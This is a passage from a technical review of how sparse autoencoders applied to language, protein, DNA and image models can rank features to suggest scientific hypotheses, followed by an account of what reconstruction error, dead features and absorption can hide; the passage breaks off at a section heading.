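Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks, somebody had already named the concept. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and they usually contain less. But an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody asked about, which a classifier trained to detect basketball players can't do.

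Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025. It starts with texts that are each paired with a number, such as news headlines and their engagement. The researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent the texts, select the features that best predict the number, and have a language model describe each selected feature. Each description becomes a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention X get more engagement". HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, fitting a topic model or counting word sequences, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

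In this argument, a concept is "unknown" if the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Surprise is familiar, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks. Because such concepts need not be new to science, success with headlines is only weak evidence that SAEs can find ones that are. The method also works only if a language model can put the feature into words.

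The claim that SAEs do worse on known concepts is only roughly true. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages (viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA), tested an SAE feature that the developers of the DNA language model Evo 2 had associated with them. The feature fired cleanly in some genomes and noisily in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.680 of a classifier trained on Evo 2. SAE features did no worse than the model's activations in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga, 2026). This study predicted the melting temperatures of nanobodies, which are small single-domain antibodies, using a version of ESM-2 trained further for this purpose. The rank correlation with the measured temperatures was 0.787 using SAE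 features and 0.780 using the activations. With the original ESM-2, it was 0.739 and 0.695. The test set had only 147 proteins, so these results are best read as ties. Peng and colleagues themselves cite newer work in which SAEs do well on known concepts, and they don't claim that SAEs must fail there.

The main argument for using SAEs to find unknown concepts is that candidates are easy to check. Once a feature has a description, anyone can label the headlines for that concept directly and test the correlation without using the SAE again. A feature that detects its concept unreliably therefore does little harm here, though the same fault would make it a bad detector. The check can remove wrong candidates, but it can't recover concepts the SAE missed. SAEs can miss concepts because they lose information, which also makes them worse at detection.

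The list could also contain individual neurons instead of SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that individual neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. If this finding extends to scientific models, researchers could rank neurons by the same methods and avoid reconstruction error.

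### Ranking by how well a feature separates two groups

Some subspecies of the butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* look almost identical because the two species mimic each other. Biologists spent decades finding the small color-pattern differences that distinguish them. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features could lead a researcher to the same differences using only photographs and subspecies labels.

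They trained SAEs on activations from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, for 24,800 *Heliconius* photographs. DINOv3 divides each photograph into patches and computes an activation for every patch, so a feature has hundreds of values per photograph. The ranking reduces these to one score per feature:

1. For each photograph, keep only the feature's highest value in any patch.
2. Put the photographs of both subspecies in one list, sort them from the lowest value to the highest, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
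3. Add up the numbers given to the second subspecies, and call the sum $T$.
4. Calculate $U$ and then the selectivity, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of photographs of each subspecies:

$$U = n_1 n_2 + \frac{n_2(n_2+1)}{2} - T, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right| \times 2$$

If no values are tied, $U$ is the number of pairs of photographs, one from each subspecies, in which the first subspecies has the higher value. Suppose a feature's values are 9, 7, 6 and 2 in four photographs of *erato*, and 5, 3 and 1 in three of *melpomene*. Sorted from lowest to highest, the *melpomene* photographs are in places 1, 3 and 4, so $T = 8$ and $U = 12 + 6 - 8 = 10$. *Erato* has the higher value in 10 of the 12 pairs. The selectivity is |10/12 − 0.5| × 2, or about 0.67, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). If the two subspecies swapped values, $U$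 would be 2 but the selectivity would still be 0.67, because a marking that only *melpomene* has is just as useful for telling the two apart.

Seven photographs would be far too few for a real ranking. A feature whose values were pure noise would still separate four photographs from three perfectly 2 times in 35, so a dictionary of 16,384 such features would contain more than 900 with a perfect score. With ten photographs of each subspecies, the expected number falls to about 0.2.

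Selectivity also penalizes rare traits. Suppose a feature perfectly detects a marking that occurs in a fifth of one subspecies and never in the other. Any butterfly with the marking certainly belongs to the first subspecies. But the feature is zero in most photographs of both subspecies, and if tied photographs share their average rank, its selectivity is only 0.2. A feature that is active in every photograph and only tends to be higher for one subspecies could easily score higher.

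Beattie and colleagues ranked the features for three pairs of mimics, and a co-author who is an expert on *Heliconius* wings examined the top five for each pair. In all three pairs, the highest-ranked feature matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing rays, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. Known traits made up 60 to 100 percent of each top five. The ranking also exposed a labeling error, because the photograph labeled *melpomene* with the highest value for one feature turned out to be of an *erato*.

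These results show that a researcher who knew none of the traits could have found several by looking at five features per pair. They are less informative about new traits, because a ranking that returned only known traits would score 100 percent. The percentages imply that two to four of the fifteen features matched no known trait, and a researcher looking for new traits would want to follow those up. They may reflect real differences between the wings or some other difference between the two sets of photographs, such as the lighting, and the selectivity score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Beattie and colleagues present the study as a validation of the method and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

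Microscope images are harder to interpret than images of butterflies, where an expert can at least see which part of the wing a feature responds to. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on microscope images of cells in which researchers had disabled chosen genes. Several of them work at Valence Labs and Recursion, which use such images in drug discovery. The paper's score is also called selectivity, but it is defined as the share of images with a given label in which a feature is active, minus the share of other images in which it is active. With two groups and a feature that is either on or off, the two definitions give the same number, apart from the sign.

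Much of the variation between cell images is unrelated to disabled genes, because cells also look different at different stages of their cycle. Donhauser and colleagues therefore measured the variation among untreated cells and scaled it down before training the dictionary, so that more of its features would represent the effects of the genes. Even so, some of the most selective features tracked the experimental batch an image came from.

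One feature was associated with disabling the genes for adherens junctions, which hold neighboring cells together. Disabling a gene fails in some cells, and the labels don't record which. In five images, an expert judged 93 cells to be affected and 31 to be unaffected. The feature's heatmap was bright over all 93 affected cells and dark over 27 of the 31 unaffected ones, so the feature provides information that the labels lack. However, the expert judged the cells by their shape in the same images, so the agreement shows only that the feature tracks a visible change. Staining each cell for the missing protein would test whether the feature also identifies the cells in which the gene was disabled.

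The dictionary may not have added much to what biologists could already measure. A set of 964 measurements designed by experts separated the genetic changes slightly better than the learned features did. The two sets also tended to detect the same genes well, with a correlation of 0.71.

### Ranking by what a classifier relies on

Selectivity needs two labeled groups and considers each feature on its own. If a trained classifier already exists, researchers can rank features by how much its output depends on them. The standard tool is gradient attribution. In its simplest form, the attribution of feature $i$ for one input is

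$$a_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the feature's value and $y$ is the classifier's score. If a feature has the value 2 and a small increase raises the score at a rate of 0.3 per unit, its attribution is 0.6. This estimates how far the score would fall if the feature were zero, and a computer can obtain the estimate for every feature in one backward pass through the network. It is only an estimate, because the rate may change along the way. For instance, if either of two features is enough to push the score to its ceiling, a small change in one of them has almost no effect, and both get attributions near zero.

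Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) applied gradient attribution to Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA sequences and their methylation. Methylation is the pattern of chemical tags that helps control which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades computes an activation for each fragment. A second network combines these activations within each region of the genome, then across regions, to predict whether the person has Alzheimer's disease. The startup Prima Mente built Pleiades and trained this classifier on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

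The team first trained probes, simple classifiers that test whether an activation contains a given piece of information. The activations encoded a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its position in the genome less well. But a probe can't show which information the diagnosis depends on, so the team trained an SAE on the last layer and calculated attributions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

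Fragment length is plausibly connected to disease because it reflects how the cell had packed its DNA. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, each holding about 147 base pairs, or 167 with the DNA linking it to the next. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection. For Alzheimer's, earlier work had pointed to methylation, and Goodfire says the team expected it to be the dominant signal.

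The discovery involved a concept the team already knew. Fragment length was on the team's list of probes before anyone trained the SAE, and a researcher who had scored the nine features against it would have found nine matches. The team hadn't expected fragment length to matter so much. This fits the narrow meaning of "unknown" in Peng and colleagues, but it doesn't show that attribution can find a concept that no one has thought to measure.

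### Testing fragment length without the model

The team then tested the idea with a model that uses no activations from Pleiades. They calculated seven summaries of fragment length, such as the mean and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 measurements they kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training group, and fitted a logistic regression to them. With 2,478 candidates and 81 people, some measurements will look useful by luck, and resampling the same 81 people only partly guards against this. The idea should therefore be judged by the result from an independent group of 25 people.

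The table gives that result as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. This is the same quantity as $U/(n_1 n_2)$ in the butterfly study, so 0.5 is what chance would give. Goodfire chose the methylation and cell-type measurements by the same procedure as the fragment lengths. The cell-type measurements estimate which kinds of cell the DNA came from.

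| Measurements used | AUROC in 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length does better than chance, though its interval starts not far above 0.5. The evidence that it beats methylation is weaker, because their intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. An interval for the difference, calculated on the same 25 people, would be more informative. The gain from combining measurements, from 0.78 to 0.84, is too small to interpret in a group this size.

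The final classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients and controls, so it doesn't seem to detect neurodegenerative disease in general. That makes a specific link to Alzheimer's more likely, but it doesn't rule out a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were handled, since the Parkinson's data might not share it. The independent group provides stronger evidence against such a quirk, because the signal was still present there even though the group differed from the training group in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample processing.

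Goodfire calls the study an early proof of concept. It acknowledges that both groups are small and come from a limited population, and that fragment length may predict the diagnosis because of a confounder instead of the disease. It also says that finding a biological mechanism would take experiments, and that validation in larger groups was under way in January 2026. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire sells interpretability products, with life sciences as one of its two lines, and Prima Mente developed Pleiades.

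The team could have run the same regression on fragment lengths without examining Pleiades's internals. The interpretability work gave them a reason to try it before many other possibilities, which can save a lot of time. But the AUROC of 0.78 is evidence about fragment length, not about how reliably attribution finds good hypotheses. To measure that reliability, researchers would have to test the hypotheses suggested by many top-ranked features and count how many hold up.

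### Ranking with laboratory measurements

Proteins have an advantage over blood samples because laboratories have already measured the effects of thousands of mutations. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* shows why such measurements help narrow the list. MotifAE is an SAE for ESM-2 with an extra loss term that penalizes abrupt changes in a feature along the chain, pushing each residue's feature values to be similar to those of at least one of the next three residues. This makes features fire over continuous stretches, which is how motifs occur, and raised the median AUROC for locating 270 known motifs from 0.80 to 0.88.

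MotifAE has 40,960 features, and 6,421 of them fire coherently on stretches of 5 to 30 residues. For each of these, the researchers aligned up to 1,000 of the stretches and calculated how often each amino acid appears at five central positions. Some of the patterns are clear enough that they may be motifs nobody has described. About 400 features are probably uninteresting because they respond almost exclusively to a single amino acid, much like those Simon and Zou found in a scrambled model. Filtering for coherence removes 84 percent of the features, but thousands of candidates remain, and nothing indicates what any of them does.

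To connect features with a function, the researchers gave every feature an on-off switch. They rebuilt the activations from only the features switched on and had ESM-2 use these rebuilt activations to predict the effects of mutations. They trained only the switches, to make the predictions match laboratory measurements of how mutations change a protein domain's stability. Training left 1,404 features on. On 127 domains with little similarity to those used in training, the predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.61 with the measurements. ESM-2 alone reached 0.43 on the full set of domains.

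This test uses laboratory data, but it supports the 1,404 features only as a group, since any one of them could be useless without affecting the result much. The group's main characteristic is also consistent with existing knowledge. The features tend to fire on residues buried inside the protein, and biochemists have long known that a well-packed core makes a protein stable. The researchers then designed domains to be more stable by strengthening these features, but they evaluated the designs only by computer.

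Murakami and colleagues ranked single features and proposed specific mutations. They used a version of ESM-2 trained on the measured melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies. They averaged each SAE feature's activation over a nanobody's residues, fitted a linear model to predict melting temperature from all 10,240 averages, and ranked the features by their weights in this model. Because there are far more features than proteins, very different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, so a feature's exact rank means little.

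The top of the list was still sensible. The first feature fired on a position known to stabilize nanobodies, and the eighth on a cysteine that forms an essential bond within the protein. The fourth and tenth suggested less familiar candidates, a tyrosine at position 104 and a methionine at position 41. Several others in the top ten were hard to interpret because they did not fire at any particular position.

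The researchers then simulated nine mutations with a method that calculates the change in folding energy from physical forces. In eight of the nine, the simulation and the linear model agreed on whether the mutation would make the protein more or less stable. If each mutation had a 50 percent chance of agreement, eight or more agreements would occur about 2 percent of the time. But the nine mutations come from three proteins, and most are at neighboring positions, so they are not independent tests.

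The results for position 104 are more convincing than those for position 41. A tyrosine at 104 stabilized the protein in the simulation, while a tyrosine at 102 or 103 did not, and the linear model predicted the same. In another nanobody, methionine was stabilizing at all three positions tested, 40, 41 and 42. The simulation showed the largest gain at 41, but the linear model predicted nearly twice as large a gain at 42. All three count as agreements, although they give little reason to think that position 41 is special. The simulations also started from structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, not measured ones. One of the three authors works at the company Epsilon Molecular Engineering.

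### Why the evidence has to come from outside the model

Suppose a laboratory had processed the patients' blood a day later than everyone else's, and the delay had changed the fragment lengths. A classifier would learn to use fragment length, and attribution would rank the fragment-length features highest. Setting them to zero would ruin the predictions. The features would pass every test inside the model, but the hypothesis about Alzheimer's would still be false. Testing the classifier on held-out people from the same laboratory wouldn't reveal the problem, because their samples would have the same fault. Activations and interventions can show what the model learned from its data, but not whether the data reflect the disease.

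Models of gene activity provide an example of the gap. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* changed features in Geneformer and scGPT and recorded which later features responded. When the starting features were chosen for their annotations, 50 to 68 percent of the connected pairs shared a biological label. With randomly chosen features, the share was 22 to 26 percent, still well above chance. But when the study used the connections to predict how real cells respond to the suppression of a gene, the predictions beat the baseline by only 0.03 percentage points in one cell line and 0.35 in another. The shared labels alone therefore don't show that the models learned how genes control each other. Kendiukhov's knockdown results for transcription factors support the same conclusion.

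### The missing laboratory confirmation

None of these studies reports a laboratory experiment that confirmed a hypothesis drawn from an unmatched feature. The butterfly study recovered known traits, and the fragment-length result concerns a known measurement in existing blood samples. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* used published laboratory data for a large group of features, and the nanobody mutations exist only in simulation. Silberg and colleagues had a different kind of success, finding 491 missing labels that extend existing categories to more proteins.

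A confirmed case may exist elsewhere. The AI podcast Latent Space presents SAEs on Biohub's protein model ESMC as a way to find new features that predict unknown biology. It also mentions laboratory validation, but for molecules that the models helped design. Biohub's announcement of an online seminar, *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, describes using features to find functional relatives of unannotated proteins. A laboratory could check each predicted relationship.

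The hypothesis about the tyrosine at position 104 is probably the easiest of these to test. A laboratory would make three variants of the same nanobody, with the tyrosine at position 102, 103 or 104, and measure their melting temperatures. The linear model predicts changes of −0.75, −0.22 and +0.58 °C, respectively. These exact figures are unreliable because the fine-tuned model misses a nanobody's melting temperature by 5 °C on average, although its errors may be smaller for nearly identical proteins. The useful prediction is that only the variant with the tyrosine at position 104 will become more stable. If all three variants melted at higher temperatures, the tyrosine would seem to help anywhere in that stretch, which would contradict the feature-based hypothesis about what makes position 104 different.

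## Searching the reconstruction error and the dead features

An SAE can miss a concept that the model represents. Sorting and ranking the features that fire won't reveal that concept, because it is left in the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

### How much a small error can hide

Researchers usually describe the error by its share of the activations' total variance, but even a small share could include many rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present at 1 position in 10,000, and that at those positions it carries 20 percent of the average variance. Its contribution to the total is 0.20 × 1/10,000, or 0.002 percent. An SAE that explains 91 percent of the variance leaves 9 percent, which has room for 4,500 such concepts. One that explains 99.9 percent still leaves room for 50. These are upper limits, because the error may contain no concepts.

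The total can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies language models in which a few dimensions take enormous values at some positions. Because of these values, about 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B lies along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so it can explain 99.96 percent of the total variance while leaving 33 percent of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

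If the concept in the illustration carries 20 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction, that 33 percent could hold 16,500 concepts like it. The SAE with an error of 0.04 percent could therefore be missing more concepts than the one with an error of 9 percent. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen this reduced the error in the other directions by about a third.

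A small share of the variance can have a large effect on what the model does. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They split a model's activation patterns for various concepts into a part tied to particular output words and a remainder. The first part held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped it for the same part of another concept's pattern, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, the other concept appeared there in 5 percent of trials.

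### Splitting the error into two parts

The size of the error doesn't show what it contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested how much of it follows from the activation by a simple rule. They split each activation into three parts:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

The first part is the SAE's reconstruction. The second, the linear error, is the best prediction of $\mathbf{e}$ from $\mathbf{x}$ using a fixed matrix $\mathbf{B}$ (plus a constant, omitted from the equation). The nonlinear error $\mathbf{r}$ is what remains.

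Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the SAE rebuilds the first two but always returns zero for the third. A matrix that copies the third number predicts this error perfectly. If the SAE instead gets the first number wrong only when the second is unusually large, no matrix can predict the error exactly. A large linear error therefore suggests that the SAE is missing whole directions.

Engels and colleagues measured this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted $\mathbf{B}$ on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It explained about half of the error vector's variance, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted the error's squared length better, typically explaining over 90 percent of the variance, with a range of 70 to 95 percent.

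The error's length should be predictable if much of the error consists of missing features in nearly perpendicular directions, because each feature adds its squared length to the error's squared length when it is present. A weighted sum can detect these features and add up their contributions. The predicted error can't be explained only by SAEs making their reconstructions too short, by about 10 percent here. That would also produce a linear error, but it would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine of 1, and the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5.

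To see whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in content, the researchers trained a new SAE on each. The SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59 percent in the nonlinear error. Features from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on a test of whether a written description predicts where a feature fires. Both results are consistent with most missing features being in the linear error, but the differences are modest. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained about 40 percent of its variance, so that part is also worth searching.

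Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces, such as wrong values for features it has learned. They think the linear part combines missing features with dense activity, which doesn't break down into a few directions at a time. When they added known amounts of noise to artificial activations built from real SAE features, their estimates of the two kinds of error tracked the noise well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.98. The method worked less well on activations built from random directions, so it depends on how the model arranges its features, which nobody knows exactly.

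### What a larger dictionary leaves behind

A larger SAE has room for more concepts, but it reconstructs mostly the same tokens poorly as a smaller one does. Engels and colleagues could predict the larger SAE's squared error at each token well by multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a single constant, although the predictions got worse as the difference in size grew. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same when the number of active features was kept about the same.

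For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fitted share of unexplained variance as $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of features. By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 features leaves 31 percent unexplained, and one of about a million leaves 22 percent. Multiplying the number of features by 64 removes less than a third of the error. The formula never falls below 18.6 percent, but the survey notes that this floor is an extrapolation from the sizes tested, so it doesn't prove that every method would hit the same limit.

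### Dictionaries trained on one subject

Training on a narrower range of text is an alternative to adding more features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same models trained on broad text. On medical text, their SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance. The remaining error was also harder to predict linearly, which by the reasoning of Engels and colleagues means that the medical SAEs missed fewer medical concepts.

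The new features included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations. Examples of Gemma Scope features on the same text included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". A dictionary trained on all kinds of text has to use much of its capacity for patterns that occur throughout.

The evidence from O'Neill and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. One dataset of medical entrance exam questions supplied 183,000 of the roughly 195,000 examples, so some of the gain may come from learning the style of those exams. A smaller linear error also doesn't show that every concept has a feature, since by the earlier arithmetic even a tiny error can hide many rare concepts.

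### Concepts that are not single directions

A concept may also be missing from the list of features even though the SAE reconstructs it well. An SAE treats each concept as a single direction, but some concepts don't fit on one. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop, because Monday follows Sunday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, colors, temperatures and years along curved shapes, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model uses the geometry.

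An SAE could represent a curved shape with a small group of features that together span the space containing it. A loop lying in a plane, for example, needs only a few. Bhalla and colleagues found that the SAEs they tested spread each shape over many more features. Each feature covered part of the shape, and these parts overlapped. When the shape represented calendar years, some features tracked the decade, while others fired on years with a particular last digit. Someone who examined only the feature for years ending in 7 might never discover that the model has an ordered representation of time.

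To find such groups without labels, the researchers recorded only whether each feature was on or off for each input. They then fitted an Ising model, a model from physics that assigns each pair of features a number for how much one being on raises or lowers the chance that the other is on, after accounting for all the other features. Features that cover neighboring parts of a shape may fire together, and features that cover distant parts may exclude each other; both patterns produce a strong link. Groups of strongly linked features included known shapes for temperature, color and political bias. The method also found a shape nobody had described, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

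This is a good example of finding a concept that is unlabeled in the sense that nobody thought to look for it. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping features from three known shapes. Grouping by similarity of direction, the method mentioned earlier, failed to separate the shapes, while grouping by Ising links succeeded. However, the comparison used only three features per shape, and the researchers call this kind of recovery unreliable because many features respond to more than one concept.

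Curved concepts may also use up capacity that rare concepts need. A larger dictionary will keep dividing a common shape if adding one more feature to it reduces the loss more than adding the first feature for a rare concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) works out when this would happen, but leaves open whether it does in practice. In its toy experiments, SAEs stopped dividing a shape early if the concept also varied in strength.

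### Why features die

Dead features also waste capacity. Researchers count a feature as dead if it doesn't fire over a chosen number of activations, for example 5 million in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025). If that number is too small, very rare features look dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that many features it counted as dead did fire, but much less often than its counting window required.

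The share of dead features varies widely. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that the same settings left almost no features dead on the language model GPT-2 but 72 percent dead on the protein structure model AlphaFold 3. They traced most of the difference to how the features start out.

Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, a feature's value is the dot product of its encoder weights $\mathbf{w}$ with the activation, plus constants that start at zero. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation, this value has a fixed part and a part that varies with the input:

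$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Suppose one dimension is close to 1,000 for every input, while the others vary by about 1. A feature whose encoder weight on that dimension starts at +0.01 gets about +10 from it on every input, so it always fires. A feature whose weight starts at −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires. Training adjusts a feature's encoder weights only on inputs where it fires, so the second feature stays dead.

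Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma$, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random starting weights and a test on 100,000 inputs, they derive the share of features whose value is never positive as $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$ and 39 percent at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold 3. In a TopK SAE, more features die because they never rank among the $k$ highest. Their formula for that case, which is most accurate when $\gamma$ is large, is

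$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is again the number of features. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that began dead in this way.

The second formula also implies that a larger dictionary starts with a larger share of dead features. With $\gamma = 4$ and 64 active features, 91 percent of 8,192 features start dead, compared with 99 percent of 131,072. The larger dictionary has 16 times as many features but starts with only 2.3 times as many live ones, about 1,680 instead of 720. Training revives many of the dead features, but in the weather model study this took much longer in sparser SAEs, especially large ones, and some never used all their features.

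Features can also die later if a high learning rate or a heavy sparsity penalty pushes their values below zero on every input. If the training data never contain a concept, training gives the SAE no signal to develop a feature for it.

### Reviving dead features

The most common remedy is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead features something to learn. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) writes it as

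$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is an attempt to rebuild the error using only the dead features with the highest values. The loss thus makes unused features search the error during training. Another remedy, resampling, periodically gives dead features new weights that point toward whatever the SAE is reconstructing badly.

The auxiliary loss can greatly reduce the number of dead features. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), standard SAEs trained without it on Qwen3-8B had 61 to 83 percent dead features, depending on the layer. With the loss and a larger dictionary, almost none were dead. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found about 75 percent dead features without the loss and 25 percent with it. But the loss can't help a feature whose value is always negative, because the value is set to zero before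 the feature can contribute to $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$.

Subtracting the average activation before training brought the share close to zero, because it removes the fixed part of each feature's value. It also helped the SAE find known concepts. An ordinary dictionary of 2,048 features matched 61 of 187 Swiss-Prot concepts, and making it four times as large raised this only to 73. Subtracting the average instead raised it to 100 with no extra features. A match required an F1 above 0.7, stricter than the 0.5 in Simon and Zou's earlier study.

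Subtracting the average activation doesn't always prevent dead features. For the DNA model Evo 1, 58 percent of features were still dead after training, because 4 of the 4,096 principal directions hold 99 percent of the variance, which leaves little for most features to capture. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in all directions solved this.

### Telling a training failure from missing test data

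A feature may never fire on a test set because it is broken or because the test set doesn't contain its concept. The radiology study has a feature for an elevated hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs). Its description predicts very well where it fires (F1 of 0.97), but it fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. A random test set of 1,000 samples would contain no such sample about 73 percent of the time.

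The first check is whether the feature fires on the SAE's training data. If it does, the test set is probably too small or too narrow. If it doesn't fire on $N$ random training samples, its true firing rate there is probably below $3/N$, the usual 95 percent limit. For 5 million samples, that is less than one in 1.6 million.

If a feature activates on neither, its encoder weights can be compared with those in saved copies of the SAE from early in training. Weights that have hardly changed indicate that the feature never learned anything. If the feature's highest value before the cutoff at zero is far below zero and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}$ accounts for most of the gap, the average activation is the likely cause of the inactivity. Retraining with the average subtracted should then reduce the number of dead features.

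The researcher can also run the feature on specialized data, such as proteins from unusual organisms or text in another language. Even a feature with random weights will fire on some inputs, so a better test is to remove the feature's contribution and see whether the reconstruction of those inputs gets worse. It should get worse if the feature learned a real concept, but it will usually improve if the weights are random.

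Even a feature that training ruined doesn't show that the model lacks a concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. They make this point when discussing absorption, which affects features that aren't dead.

### Absorption

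Absorption occurs when a feature for a general concept doesn't activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature activates instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names such as Mary, Lily and Jane. If the dictionary also has a feature for "Lily", training tends to turn the general feature into one for every female name except Lily.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for female names and one for that particular name. Using two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along the sum needs a value of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41, and it reconstructs the activation equally well. In a TopK SAE, the single feature takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two. The reconstruction still contains the information that Lily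 is a female name, but inside a feature that appears to detect only one word.

To measure absorption, researchers need a concept with a known answer, and the standard choice is a word's first letter. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train a simple classifier on the activations to detect a property such as starting with S, and identify the main features for it. They then look for words where these features do not fire but the classifier is correct. If another feature fires there and contributes strongly along the classifier's direction, it has absorbed the case. If this happens for 3 words in 10, the score in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) is 30 percent.

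This is easy to overlook when checking a feature against labels. A feature with perfect precision that misses 30 percent of its cases has an F1 of 0.82, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. The missed cases belong to whichever special cases have features of their own, often the common ones, so someone using the feature as a detector could miss the same kind of case every time.

Larger dictionaries can make absorption worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a comparison of more than 200 SAEs in which increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction in every type of SAE but worsened absorption in all except Matryoshka SAEs. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to judging sparsity one input at a time, and adds a term that rewards using the same features consistently across inputs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked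 Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption in two language models by disrupting the patterns of words that occur together in the training text.

An unlabeled concept has no classifier to show which cases a feature misses. A researcher can still look for inputs whose activations point strongly along the feature's direction but on which the feature doesn't fire, and check which other features do. If the same narrow feature keeps firing on these inputs, absorption is a likely explanation.

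### A procedure for searching the error

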